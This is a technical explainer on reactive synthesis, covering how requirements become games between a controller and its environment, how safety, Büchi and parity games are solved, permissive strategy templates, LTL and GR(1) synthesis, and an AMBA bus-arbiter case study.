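# Synthesising Controllers for Safety-Critical Systems from Multi-Player Games

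## How a requirement becomes a game between a controller and its environment

Reactive synthesis automatically derives a controller from a requirement, which is a precise statement of what a system must do. The controller is the part of the system that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as the program that works a car's anti-lock brakes. Its environment is everything that affects the system but that the controller does not choose, such as the road surface, the driver's braking and sensor failures. Synthesis models the controller and the environment as players in a game, looks for a strategy that meets the requirement whatever the environment does, and uses that strategy as the controller.

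Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* distinguishes reactive systems, which keep exchanging signals with their surroundings, from programs that read an input, produce an output and stop. Circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers are all reactive. A payroll program is correct if its final figures are right, but a brake controller produces no final result, so engineers have to judge it by its whole run, which they model as infinite. A requirement, usually called a *specification*, therefore divides infinite runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

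### Testing, verification and synthesis

Testing runs a finished system on a selection of inputs, so it can find faults but leaves open what happens on untried inputs. Model checking, an automatic form of verification, checks every behaviour of a mathematical model of the design against the specification. Both require someone to write the design first. Randour, in *Automated synthesis of reliable and efficient systems through game theory*, contrasts verification, which examines a model that already exists, with synthesis, which starts from the specification and builds a system that satisfies it by construction. Piterman (2022), in *Reactive Synthesis*, asks why engineers who can already write a specification precise enough to verify against should not go straight from it to the system.

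Synthesis can also determine whether any correct design exists, which checking a single design cannot. A specification is *realisable* if at least one controller can meet it against every environment the model allows. If a specification is unrealisable, every design that engineers write for it will fail verification. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper write in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* that the subtle way to make a specification unrealisable is to specify the behaviour of something outside the designer's control. For example, "the lawn stays dry" is a consistent requirement, but no lawnmower can meet it because a lawnmower cannot control the rain.

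Engineers who use synthesis still have to write the specification, and any mistakes in it go directly into the product. Finkbeiner's example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients. It must never grant the resource to both at once, and it must eventually grant every request. One solution is a five-state machine that keeps track of who has asked. Another ignores the requests and keeps alternating grants between the two clients. Both satisfy the specification, so a synthesis tool may return either. An engineer who wants to rule out unrequested grants must add that requirement to the specification.

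### Church's question and its answers

The logician Alonzo Church raised the problem in a 1957 talk, published as *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis* (1960). Given a requirement expressed in a suitable logic, the task is to find a circuit that satisfies it or to show that none exists. Drucker and Rabinovich (2025), in *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems*, point out that Church did not limit the question to finite-state machines; later researchers narrowed it. Salomaa, in *Myhill, Church and Others*, quotes the definition of an automaton from Church's lecture at the 1962 International Congress of Mathematicians in Stockholm, *Logic, arithmetic, and automata* (1963). In that definition, the states of the input elements are "imposed from outside" and the states of all the other elements follow from the workings of the machine. The environment corresponds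 to the source of those inputs, and the controller corresponds to the machine.

*Church's Problem and a Tour through Automata Theory* (Thomas, 2008) gives a small example. A machine receives an endless stream of bits and must immediately answer each one with a bit of its own. It must answer every 1 with a 1, never output two 0s in a row, and output infinitely many 0s if it receives infinitely many 0s. Always answering 1 meets the first two conditions but fails the third. A machine that answers 1 with 1, and 0 with the opposite of its last output, meets all three and needs only one bit of memory.

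The machine must produce each output before it receives later inputs, which makes the problem harder than ordinary logic. Piterman gives a specification that requires the first output to be 1 exactly when a 1 appears somewhere in the input. Every input stream has a correct first output, but no machine can always produce it, because it is due before the rest of the stream arrives.

Büchi and Landweber (1969), in *Solving sequential conditions by finite-state strategies*, answered Church's question for specifications in a logic that can quantify over moments in time and over sets of moments. They cast their argument as a game, a form they credit to Robert McNaughton. At each moment one player picks an input, and the other, who has seen every input so far, picks an output. The second player wins if the two infinite sequences together satisfy the specification. In the 1967 Purdue University report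 of the same title, they showed that a winning strategy for the second player is the same thing as a solution to Church's problem. Their main theorem is that in every such finite-state game, one of the players has a winning strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. The finite automaton makes the result useful to engineers, because they can build one. Michael Rabin solved the problem differently in the same period, using automata that read infinite trees.

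The theorem came with an algorithm, but a hopelessly slow one. Translating a formula of this logic into an automaton can take time that grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, and Finkbeiner recalls that Larry Stockmeyer, in a 1974 thesis, called the search for an efficient method "foredoomed". Progress came with a more modest language, linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL uses operators such as "always" and "eventually" to state how events must be ordered over an infinite run. By Piterman's account, the first attempts to synthesise programs from temporal logic, in the early 1980s, left the opponent out by looking for a run that satisfies the formula, as if the environment would cooperate. For example, a specification might require that every input of 1 be met with an output of 0 now and an output of 1 at some later time. Many runs satisfy this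 specification, but no controller can meet it if the environment sends 1 at every step. *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) brought the opponent back by treating LTL synthesis as a two-player game. The worst-case running time is still doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which Finkbeiner calls "far from cheap" but much closer to practicality than what came before.

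### Two vehicles and one corridor

In a small example of such a game, two vehicles, A and B, share a corridor wide enough for only one. The controller being synthesised drives A, and its environment drives B. Each vehicle is either waiting outside (W) or in the corridor (C). Both start outside and they take turns, with A moving first. On its turn, a waiting vehicle may enter or keep waiting, and a vehicle in the corridor may stay or leave, which returns it to W. If both are in the corridor, they have crashed.

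Each state must record the positions of A and B and whose turn it is, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. In the table, WC-A is the state in which A waits, B is inside and it is A's turn.

| State | First option for the mover | Second option for the mover |
|---|---|---|
| WW-A | A waits: WW-B | A enters: CW-B |
| WC-A | A waits: WC-B | A enters: CC-B (crash) |
| CW-A | A leaves: WW-B | A stays: CW-B |
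| CC-A (crash) | A leaves: WC-B | A stays: CC-B (crash) |
| WW-B | B waits: WW-A | B enters: WC-A |
| WC-B | B leaves: WW-A | B stays: WC-A |
| CW-B | B waits: CW-A | B enters: CC-A (crash) |
| CC-B (crash) | B leaves: CW-A | B stays: CC-A (crash) |

The rules include every move the vehicles can make, even unwise ones, so A can drive into an occupied corridor. The two crash states have outgoing moves only so that every run can continue forever. A loses any run that passes through either one.

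The *arena* is a graph (V, E), where V is the set of states and E is the set of moves between them. V splits into V₀, the states where the controller moves, and V₁, the states where the environment moves. Every state has at least one outgoing move. The corridor has four states of each kind, and every move leads from one kind to the other. The synthesis games in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) also alternate in this way, though the general definition does not require it.

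A *play* is one infinite run through the arena. In one play, A enters, B waits, A leaves, B waits again, and these four moves repeat for ever: WW-A, CW-B, CW-A, WW-B, WW-A and so on.

A *strategy* is a rule that tells a player what to do after each history. Formally, a strategy for the controller is a function *f* that takes any finite sequence of states ending in some *v* from V₀ and returns a state reachable from *v* in one move. "Enter whenever B is outside, and leave at the next opportunity" is a strategy for A that depends only on the current state. "Enter only if B has waited on its last two turns" is a strategy that needs some memory.

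An *objective* is the set of plays that count as success for a player. Objectives mostly come from two kinds of requirements. A *safety requirement* is that something bad never happens, such as the arbiter granting both clients at once. A play that breaks a safety requirement does so at an identifiable moment. A *liveness requirement* is that something good eventually happens, or keeps happening, such as the arbiter answering each request. No finite part of a play can break a liveness requirement, because the good thing may still happen later. Specifications usually need both kinds, since a machine that does nothing often satisfies a safety requirement.

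A's objective in the corridor has one part of each kind:

- Safety: the play never reaches CC-A or CC-B.
- Liveness: A gets through again and again. A gets through once each time it enters and then leaves, and it must do so infinitely often. This amounts to being inside infinitely often and outside infinitely often.

The play described above satisfies both parts only because B waited on every turn. A strategy is *winning* from a given state if every play that starts there and follows the strategy belongs to the player's objective, whatever the other player does. A player's *winning region* is the set of states from which that player has a winning strategy. Piterman introduces the idea with the game of Nim, in which players take turns to remove one or more matches from a single row, and whoever takes the last match wins. A position with only one row left is in the winning region of the player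 about to move, who can take the whole row. With two rows of one match each, the player about to move has to leave the last match to the opponent, so that position is in the opponent's winning region.

### Why the environment counts as an opponent

The game gives the environment the objective exactly opposite to the controller's, even though Vehicle B may have a courteous driver and weather has no intentions. Treating the environment as an enemy is a way to reason about all cases at once. The guarantee covers every sequence of weather, so the controller must work for the worst one, which is the one an enemy would choose. Conversely, a controller that beats an enemy with full command of the weather also works for every sequence that ordinary weather could produce.

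Randour's lawnmower example shows how this way of reasoning affects a design. The mower has a solar battery and a fuel tank, neither of which may run out. It must cut the grass infinitely often, and its actions must take less than 10 time units on average. In sunshine it can mow slowly, which takes 10 units and always succeeds, or fast, which takes 2 units but may wake the garden's cat. If the cat attacks, the mower returns to its base for repairs, which takes 40 units, and the grass stays uncut. The controller that Randour presents never mows fast, because the cat could attack every time. A real cat would not, so a mower that sometimes took the risk might well finish sooner. But a designer who doesn't know how often the cat attacks needs this caution to guarantee the requirements. A designer who does know can write that probability into the model, which produces a different kind of game.

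Abadi and colleagues proved that, for practically any specification people can write in temporal logic, if a designer can produce correct behaviour for each fully predictable environment separately, then a single controller can handle them all. Knowing in advance exactly how the environment will respond to everything therefore doesn't make such a specification easier to satisfy. When no controller exists, some particular environment defeats every design, including designs made with full knowledge of it. Designers can make the specification easier to satisfy by excluding some of the environment's behaviours from the model, with an assumption such as "B never stays in the corridor for ever". The corridor rules contain no such assumption.

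However, the opponent can make only the moves the arena allows. This arena does not let B move twice in a row or reverse into A outside the corridor, so the guarantee does not cover those cases. Strict turn-taking is an idealisation. Abadi and colleagues remark that a real system and its environment "do not take turns as politely as the players in a game", and models with simultaneous moves exist for systems where that matters.

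Turning a requirement into running code follows the steps that Drucker and Rabinovich find in the proof of Büchi and Landweber's theorem. Engineers write down the requirement and describe what the environment can do. A tool translates the requirement into a deterministic automaton, a finite machine that tracks whatever in a run matters for success, and turns the automaton into an arena with an objective. A solver then computes the winning region. If the starting state is in that region, the solver extracts a winning strategy as a finite-state machine that reads an input, updates its memory and emits an output. A compiler can turn this machine into a circuit or a program. Otherwise, no controller can meet the requirement in that model, and the engineers can either give the system more capabilities or weaken the requirement, the two options in Randour's diagram of the process.

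## Solving the game: safety, reachability and repeated goals

A solver has to find the states from which the controller can win, and a strategy that wins from them. For a safety requirement, it works backwards from the bad states, which the controller must avoid, and collects every state from which the environment can force the play into a bad one. This set is the environment's *attractor* of the bad states, and the controller wins from every state outside it.

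### Working backwards from a crash

The computation has four steps:

1. Start with a set that contains only the bad states.
2. Add every environment state that has at least one move into the set.
3. Add every controller state whose moves all lead into the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

One bad move is enough in step 2 because a hostile environment will take it. The controller will avoid a bad move if it can, so step 3 adds a controller state only when every move from that state is bad.

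In the corridor, the bad states are CC-A and CC-B. Step 2 adds CW-B (A inside, B waiting, B's turn) because B can drive straight in. Step 3 adds nothing, because A can wait in WW-A and WC-A and can leave in CW-A. The next pass also adds nothing, because the only environment states still outside the set, WW-B and WC-B, lead only to WW-A and WC-A. The computation stops with three states in the attractor, so A can stay safe when starting in any of the other five.

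Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, use counters to avoid rescanning the whole graph on every pass. In the safety game, each controller state has a counter for its moves that lead into the set. When a new state enters the set, the algorithm goes through the moves that lead to it. If such a move starts in an environment state, that state enters too. If it starts in a controller state, the counter there goes up by one, and the state enters once all its moves have been counted. No state enters twice, so the algorithm looks at each move at most once and runs in O(m) time, where m is the number of moves.

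The same computation gives each player a winning strategy. Every controller state outside the attractor has a move that stays outside, or step 3 would have added it. No environment state outside has a move into the attractor, or step 2 would have added it. So from any state outside, the controller stays safe forever by choosing moves that stay outside. Inside the attractor, the environment wins by moving at each turn to a state that was added on an earlier pass, which leads to a bad state after finitely many moves.

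A therefore waits in WW-A and WC-A, and leaves at once in CW-A. From the normal start, with both vehicles outside, A never enters the corridor. It leaves only if the play begins with A inside.

The solver's answer is correct, because the requirement was only to avoid crashes and a parked vehicle avoids them. A designer who wants a useful controller must also require some activity. Control theorists have run into the same problem. Walukiewicz's *A landscape with games in the background* describes a version of their task that specifies required behaviours as well as admissible ones, to exclude controllers that forbid everything.

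The simplest objective that requires something to happen is *reachability*, where the controller must bring the play into a target set at least once. The same algorithm solves it with the players' roles exchanged. The controller wins from its own attractor of the target, and from everywhere else the environment can keep the play out of the target for ever.

### Goals that must recur

A must get through the corridor repeatedly, so reaching a target once is not enough. In a *Büchi game*, named after the Büchi of the Büchi–Landweber theorem, the controller must visit a set of goal states infinitely often.

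The controller's attractor of the goal states shows where it can force one visit, but the goal itself may be a trap. After the visit, the environment may be able to push the play somewhere from which the goal is out of reach. Bertrand and colleagues deal with this by nesting attractors:

1. Compute the controller's attractor of the goal states. If it covers the whole graph, the controller wins everywhere, because after each visit it can force another.
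2. Otherwise, take the states outside it, where the environment can avoid the goal for ever, and compute the environment's attractor of those states. The environment wins from all of them.
3. Delete these states and start again on the smaller graph.

Each round deletes at least one state, so a graph with n states needs at most n rounds of two attractor computations, which takes O(mn) time.

A's objective also has a safety part, so the solver first deletes the three states of the crash attractor and solves the Büchi game on the remaining five. To get through infinitely often, A must be inside infinitely often. The only remaining state with A inside is CW-A, and the only moves into it were from CW-B and CC-B, which have been deleted. A's attractor of the goal is therefore CW-A alone, and the environment wins from the other four states. The only remaining move from CW-A is to leave for WW-B,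 so the environment's attractor also includes CW-A, and A has no winning states. Against a fully hostile B, no controller for A can both avoid a crash and get through infinitely often, so the specification is unrealisable unless engineers add an assumption about how B behaves.

### Parity games

Many specifications combine recurring goals and faults, some more important than others. A *parity game* expresses this by giving each state a number. The controller wins a play if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. An odd number represents a fault, and a larger even number represents a repair that makes up for it. For example, a designer could give 1 to an unanswered request, 2 to an answer, 3 to a breakdown and 4 to a completed overhaul. The machine may then break down infinitely often, as long as it is also overhauled infinitely often. A Büchi game is a parity game with 2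 on the goal states and 1 on all the others.

Walukiewicz notes that parity games can also encode every game with a *Muller condition*, which decides the winner from the set of states (or state labels) that occur infinitely often. The encoding may need a larger arena.

The standard recursive algorithm, named after Zielonka, appears in *Infinite games on finitely coloured graphs* (1998) and builds on earlier work by McNaughton. It takes the states with the largest number and computes their attractor for the player whom that number favours. It then removes this attractor and solves the smaller game that remains. If the other player wins from any states in the smaller game, that player also wins from them in the full game, so the algorithm removes those states together with their attractor for that player and repeats on the rest. If the other player wins nowhere, the favoured player wins everywhere.

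The following graph has five states:

| State | Number | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | controller | to q or r |
| q | 4 | environment | to p or s |
| r | 2 | environment | to p |
| s | 3 | environment | stay at s, or to t |
| t | 2 | controller | stay at t, or to s |

The algorithm shows that moving from state p to state q is a mistake, even though q has the best number for the controller.

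1. The largest number is 4, at q. The controller's attractor of q is {p, q, r}, because p can move to q and r can only move to p. The algorithm sets these states aside and solves the game on s and t.
2. The largest number there is 3, at s, which favours the environment. The environment's attractor of s is s alone, because the controller can stay at t. On t by itself, the controller wins by staying for ever on the number 2. It cannot force the play from s to t, so the algorithm removes only t. That leaves s, where the environment wins by staying for ever on the number 3.
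3. The environment's win at s also holds in the full graph. It can move from q to s, so its attractor of s is {q, s}. The controller can avoid both from p and t, and r leads only to p. The algorithm removes q and s.
4. The states p, r and t remain. Their largest number is 2, at r and t, and p can move to r, so the controller's attractor covers all three. The controller wins from each of them.

The winning strategy is to move from p to r and to stay at t. A controller that moved from p to q would reach a 4 once, but the environment could then move to s and stay there.

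In step 3, any strategy that beats the controller in the smaller game also beats it in the full graph, because the controller cannot leave the smaller game. Any controller state with a move into {p, q, r} would already belong to that attractor, so the algorithm would have set it aside too.

Each recursive call handles fewer numbers or fewer states. Bertrand and colleagues derive a running time of O(mn^(d−1)) for numbers from 1 to d, which is exponential in d and agrees with the Büchi bound when d is 2. In practice, the algorithm runs faster than this bound suggests. *A Recursive Approach to Solving Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Lehtinen, Parys and colleagues, 2022) modifies the algorithm to give it a much better worst-case running time. The original was still faster in most of the paper's tests, but the modified versions were faster on graphs designed to make the original slow.

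### Why one player always wins, and needs no memory

Every state in the five-state graph is winning for one of the two players. This is true of all parity games, so they are called *determined*. The winning player also has a *memoryless* strategy, which always makes the same move from a given state, however the play reached it. So if the controller cannot win from some state, the environment has a single memoryless strategy that defeats every controller from there, however much memory the controller has.

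This leaves finitely many strategies to consider. In the corridor, A has four states with two moves each, so it has 2⁴ = 16 memoryless strategies. To check a strategy in a parity game, a program deletes A's unused moves and looks for a reachable loop whose largest number is odd. If it finds none, the strategy wins.

Controllers for real specifications often need memory. Suppose a robot at a junction must visit both a left room and a right room infinitely often. A memoryless strategy always sends it to the same room. When a tool turns this specification into a parity game, it adds a bit to each state to record which room comes next, and the robot needs no other memory in the larger arena.

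Bertrand and colleagues derive the proof directly from the recursion. Suppose that the largest number is even and that the environment wins nowhere in the smaller game. The controller heads for the largest number whenever the play is in that number's attractor, and elsewhere follows the winning strategy for the smaller game. If the play enters the attractor infinitely often, it reaches the largest number infinitely often, and the controller wins. Otherwise the play eventually stays in the smaller game, where the controller also wins. Both strategies are memoryless and cover separate states, so together they make one memoryless strategy. The other cases are similar.

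*Memoryless determinacy of parity and mean payoff games* (Björklund, Sandberg and Vorobyov, 2004) gives a different proof, without attractors. It uses a version of the game that stops as soon as the play returns to an earlier state, and the controller wins if the largest number on the resulting loop is even. This game always ends, so working back from its possible endings shows who wins from each starting state. A winning strategy found this way may depend on the history of the play, and the main task of the proof is to remove that dependence.

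Björklund and colleagues do this by induction on the number of spare choices in the graph. When a player has several moves at a state in their own winning region, the researchers keep one winning move, delete the others and show that each state still has the same winner. Eventually neither player has a choice inside their own winning region. The researchers show that no moves then connect the two regions, so neither player can lose from a state in their own region. To carry the result back to the infinite game, they cut an infinite play into loops. If the controller follows its memoryless strategy, the largest number on every loop is even, so the largest number that recurs forever is also even.

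The argument assumes that the loop alone decides the winner. Żyndul (2026) studied games in which the path leading to the loop also counts. Parity games still need no memory under this rule, but in mean-payoff games, where the players compete over the average weight of the moves, the best strategies can need exponential memory.

### Strategies that leave moves open

If a strategy names a single move for each state and an actuator failure makes that move impossible, the controller has no alternative, even though another move might have been just as good. Engineers may also want to add a requirement later, or to choose the most efficient of several acceptable actions while the system is running. A *permissive* strategy keeps these options open by allowing a set of moves in each state.

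A safety game has a single most permissive strategy, which allows every move that stays inside the winning region and forbids the rest. It includes every other winning strategy, because leaving the region would give the environment a way to win. In the corridor, this strategy leaves A no choice, since each of A's three safe states has exactly one safe move.

This does not hold for liveness requirements. Suppose an arbiter must eventually grant a request. Any strategy that grants it after a fixed number of steps wins. But a strategy that allowed every finite delay would also allow the arbiter to wait at every step and never grant the request.

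Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) proved in *Permissive strategies* that this problem arises in every parity game that is not equivalent to a safety game. If some losing play stays inside the winning region forever, the controller can follow it for any finite number of steps and then switch to a winning strategy. A most permissive strategy would have to allow all of these finite prefixes, and therefore the whole losing play.

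Bernet and colleagues had a smaller aim, which was to find a strategy that allows everything any memoryless winning strategy allows. They turn the parity game into a safety game with counters. Each odd number has a counter that goes up when the play visits a state with that number and resets when a larger number appears. A full counter carries over to the next larger odd number, like a digit in ordinary counting, and the play is lost if the last one overflows. An overflow can happen only after the play has gone round a loop whose largest number is odd. No memoryless winning strategy allows such a loop, because the environment could repeat it for ever. Avoiding overflow is a safety requirement, so the new game has a most permissive strategy. The new arena can be exponentially larger than the original, but Bernet and colleagues show how to store the strategy with one counter setting per state.

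In *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) assign a strategy a penalty for the moves it blocks and look for the lowest average penalty per step.

### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, replace the list of allowed moves with a few local rules about how often the controller may or must use them. Any strategy that obeys the rules wins. A *strategy template* contains up to three kinds of rule:

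- The controller must never take an *unsafe* move.
- It may take a *co-live* move only finitely many times.
- A *live group* is a set of moves. If the play visits the starting state of any of them infinitely often, the controller must take some move from the group infinitely often.

In one of their examples, the controller can stay at state a or move to b, c or d, and it must visit c or d infinitely often. The template has one live group, containing the moves from a to c and from a to d. The controller may stay at a or visit b between these moves, provided that it takes at least one of the two infinitely often. If the move to d fails, the controller can use the move to c without solving the game again.

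The solver collects these rules while it runs Zielonka's recursion, without increasing the worst-case running time. To turn a finished template into an ordinary strategy, it removes the unsafe and co-live moves, then cycles through the remaining moves at each state.

Templates with live groups still leave out some winning strategies. Suppose the controller must visit d infinitely often, and the environment at b can move either to d or back to a. The template requires the controller to keep moving from a to d. But the controller could instead move from a to b, and move from a to d only when the environment has just sent it back to a. This strategy also wins, but it violates the template if the environment always moves from b to d, because the controller then never moves from a to d.

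Such omissions matter when engineers combine requirements. Anand and colleagues solve each requirement separately and then merge the templates, which gives a winning strategy as long as the templates don't conflict. They conflict, for example, if every move in a live group from some state is also co-live. The algorithm then tries to make the play leave that state permanently and solves the games again. This fails in one of their examples, where one requirement limits visits to b and the controller can satisfy the other either by returning to b for ever or by staying at a. The template for the second requirement requires moves towards b, which the first template restricts. The algorithm reports that the controller cannot win from any state, although it can win from all of them.

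Anand and colleagues found no such failure in more than 1,400 games adapted from the annual competition for synthesis tools, most of them with randomly generated extra requirements. When the requirements arrived one at a time, their tool took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for an established solver that had to start over each time. However, their tool exceeded the ten-second limit on two games, while the other solver finished every game in time. When all the requirements came at once, their tool was faster on about 90% of the games but slower on average, because it took much longer on a few hard ones.

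They also disabled randomly chosen moves in more than 200 games to imitate broken actuators. Even with 30% of the moves disabled, most games had no conflict with the original template, and the controller could keep running without a new solution. The conflicts that did occur affected very few states, and a quick check can identify those states so that engineers know which actuators need a backup. Random faults are a fairly easy test, though, because a real failure may disable every move that depends on the same motor or valve.

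*Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) later extended templates to games with random outcomes, and *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extended them to games with simultaneous moves.

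## From temporal-logic requirements to a controller

Engineers usually start with a list of requirements rather than an arena and an objective. They can write the requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), and a synthesis tool then builds the game from the formulas.

### Requirements as formulas

An LTL formula describes an infinite sequence of moments, using propositions that are either true or false at each moment. The corridor needs two propositions: *a* is true when vehicle A is inside, and *b* is true when vehicle B is inside. Each move takes the play to the next moment. The ordinary signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies) describe a single moment, and four operators connect one moment to others:

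- X φ ("next") means that φ holds at the next moment.
- F φ ("eventually") means that φ holds now or at some later moment.
- G φ ("always") means that φ holds now and at every later moment.
- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds now or later, and that φ holds at every moment before then.

Putting G in front of F gives GF φ, which means that φ holds infinitely often. A's objective in the corridor is therefore

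G ¬(*a* ∧ *b*) ∧ GF *a* ∧ GF ¬*a*

The first part is the safety requirement, and the other two make up the liveness requirement.

The designer must also state which player controls each proposition. A controller that drove both vehicles could satisfy this formula by keeping B outside, but the formula is unrealisable when the environment drives B.

### From a formula to a game

Finkbeiner derives a controller from the formula G(*r* → F *g*), where the environment controls the request *r* and the controller controls the grant *g*. The formula means that every request must receive a grant at the same moment or later.

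1. The tool translates the formula into an automaton with two states, "idle" and "pending". A request without a grant moves it from idle to pending, and a grant moves it back. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton is idle infinitely often.
2. The tool turns the automaton into an arena. In each round the controller chooses whether to grant, the environment chooses whether to request, and the automaton moves accordingly. This gives two states for the controller and four for the environment.
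3. The result is a Büchi game with idle as the goal. The controller can win by always granting, which keeps the automaton idle for ever.
4. The tool reads the controller off the strategy. Here it is a machine with a constant output.

If the system already has an arena, as the corridor does, the tool runs the automaton alongside it. Each state of the combined game pairs an arena state with an automaton state.

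The automaton for this formula is tiny, but other short formulas need huge ones. Suppose the environment sends a series of three-bit codes and then a single query, which is also three bits long. The proposition *s* marks the start of each code, *q* marks the start of the query, and the value of *p* at the next three moments gives the bits. The following formula means that some earlier code matches the query, where Xⁱ stands for i copies of X and the large ⋀ joins one clause for each bit:

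F( *s* ∧ XF *q* ∧ ⋀ᵢ₌₁,₂,₃ ( Xⁱ *p* ↔ F(*q* ∧ Xⁱ *p*) ) )

The first exponential blow-up comes from translating the formula into a *nondeterministic* automaton, which can guess. This automaton guesses which code will match, stores its bits and compares them with the query. It might have to store any of 2³ = 8 codes. In general, each state records a set of subformulas that the rest of the run must satisfy, and the number of these sets is exponential in the length of the formula.

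The second exponential comes from removing the guesses, which is called *determinisation*. Solving a game requires an automaton whose state is determined by the moves made so far. The environment may later query any of the eight codes, so a deterministic automaton must record which ones have appeared, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets. With ten-bit codes, the guessing automaton chooses among 1,024 codes, while the deterministic one must distinguish 2¹⁰²⁴ sets.

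Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula, so tools determinise to parity automata instead, which makes the game a parity game. No algorithm for full LTL synthesis can avoid the doubly exponential worst case.

### Searching for small controllers

Many realisable specifications have small controllers even though the theoretical bound on their size is enormous. *Bounded synthesis* therefore looks only for controllers up to a given size and raises the limit if it finds none. For example, no one-state arbiter can serve two clients, because its output never changes. A search that starts with the smallest machines would therefore find the two-state arbiter that alternates grants before considering Finkbeiner's five-state one.

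Bounded synthesis also avoids determinisation. The tool builds a nondeterministic automaton for the negation of the formula, so a run that visits certain marked states infinitely often shows that the controller has violated the formula. The tool imposes a stricter condition, that no run may visit these states more than k times. It tracks the visits with counters and can detect a violation as soon as a count exceeds k, so it only has to solve a safety game. If the controller loses, the tool increases k and tries again. A loss at a small k doesn't show that the specification is unrealisable, because a larger controller might still satisfy it. Only a loss at the theoretical maximum k would rule that out.

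A tool can also treat the controller's transitions and outputs as unknowns in a set of logical constraints and use a solver to find them. *Lazy Synthesis* starts with only some of the constraints. The solver proposes a controller, a checker looks for errors in it, and the tool adds constraints that rule those errors out. This continues until the checker finds no errors.

### GR(1) specifications

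Another way to reduce the computation is to restrict the formulas. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar introduced *Generalised Reactivity(1)*, or GR(1), in 2006, and *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) describes the method in full. A GR(1) specification has the form "if these assumptions hold, ensure these guarantees". Each side may contain conditions on the starting state, safety conditions that relate one moment to the next, and conditions that must hold infinitely often.

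The corridor fits this form once the designer adds two assumptions about B:

| | Assumptions about B | Guarantees by A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬*b* | ¬*a* |
| Safety | G((*a* ∧ ¬*b*) → X ¬*b*): B never enters while A is inside | G ¬(*a* ∧ *b*): no crash |
| Infinitely often | GF ¬*b*: B is outside | GF *a*: A is inside; GF ¬*a*: A is outside |

A can now get through the corridor infinitely often without a crash. It waits when B is inside, enters when the corridor is empty, and leaves on its next turn.

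The last guarantee is easy to forget. If the designer asked only for GF *a*, A could enter on its first move and stay for ever. A would then be inside infinitely often and would never crash, so a tool could correctly return this controller, even without the assumption that B keeps leaving.

GR(1) cannot express the response formula G(*r* → F *g*) directly, so the designer adds a helper proposition *h*, which is true while a request is pending, and requires GF ¬*h*. Bloem and colleagues show how to convert many other formulas by using helpers to track the past. However, GR(1) has a single implication, from all the assumptions to all the guarantees, so it cannot express several independent implications, such as "if door 1 keeps opening, keep visiting room 1, and if door 2 keeps opening, keep visiting room 2".

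### Three nested fixed points

The safety conditions determine which moves the players may make. The algorithm then handles the recurring conditions, which are p₁ to pₘ in the assumptions and q₁ to qₙ in the guarantees. Pre(S) is the set of states from which the controller can force the next state to be in S.

The algorithm finds sets of states by repeated approximation. A *least fixed point*, written μ, starts with no states and grows until nothing changes, as an attractor does. A *greatest fixed point*, written ν, starts with all states and shrinks until nothing changes. For each goal qⱼ, the algorithm computes a set Zⱼ:

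Zⱼ = μY ⋁ᵢ νX [ (qⱼ ∧ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ Pre(X)) ]

The sets Zⱼ themselves form the outermost greatest fixed point. They all start with every state and shrink together, and the goal after qₙ is q₁ again. The three parts in the square brackets are three ways for a state to qualify:

- The goal qⱼ holds, and the controller can go on to pursue the next goal.
- The controller can move closer to the goal, into the set Y collected so far.
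- The condition pᵢ is false, and the controller can keep the play where it stays false until the play moves closer to the goal. If the play never does, the environment has broken its assumption.

In the corridor, the assumption that B never enters while A is inside removes the move from CW-B to a crash. A can now stay safe in all six states without a crash, compared with five before. For the goal "A is inside", the set Y grows in three rounds:

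1. CW-A and CW-B enter first, because A is already inside.
2. WW-A enters because A can drive in. WC-A and WC-B enter in the same round through the third part of the formula. A waits while B is inside, so either B stays for ever and breaks its assumption, or B leaves and the play reaches WW-A.
3. WW-B enters because both of B's moves lead to states that are already in Y.

For the goal "A is outside", the algorithm first adds the four states where A is waiting, then CW-A, where A can leave, and then CW-B, where B can only wait. Both sets contain all six states, so the algorithm stops, and A wins from every state.

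The order in which states enter Y gives the strategy. A counter records the current goal. The controller moves to a state that entered Y earlier, or waits where an assumption is failing. When the play reaches the goal, the counter advances to the next one.

Bloem and colleagues give a bound of O(mnN²) symbolic steps, where N is the number of states. A symbolic step computes Pre for a whole set of states at once, using a compact representation called a *binary decision diagram*. A direct implementation of the three loops takes a number of steps cubic in N, and reusing intermediate results from earlier rounds reduces this to quadratic. But N is exponential in the number of propositions, so twenty propositions give about a million states. GR(1) avoids the blow-up in size from translating arbitrary formulas into automata, but the arena can still be very large.

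### An arbiter for a computer bus

Bloem and colleagues tested the method on part of an industrial standard, ARM's Advanced Microcontroller Bus Architecture (AMBA). Its high-performance bus connects up to 16 "masters", such as processor cores, with up to 16 "slaves", such as memories. Masters start transfers and slaves respond. An arbiter decides which master may use the bus.

The specification has four assumptions and eleven guarantees. One assumption is that the slave is ready infinitely often. One guarantee is that each master, infinitely often, either owns the bus or is not requesting it. Another is that the arbiter never interrupts a locked burst of four transfers, and the researchers had to encode this guarantee as a six-state automaton that counts the transfers.

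Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The tool spent only a small part of this time computing the winning region and most of it constructing the strategy, particularly reordering the decision diagrams to keep them small.

The synthesised circuits also grew quickly with the number of masters, whereas the size of the handwritten design hardly changed. The synthesised arbiter was about as large as the handwritten one for one master and about a hundred times larger for ten. It served the masters in turn and worked with handwritten masters and clients without problems.

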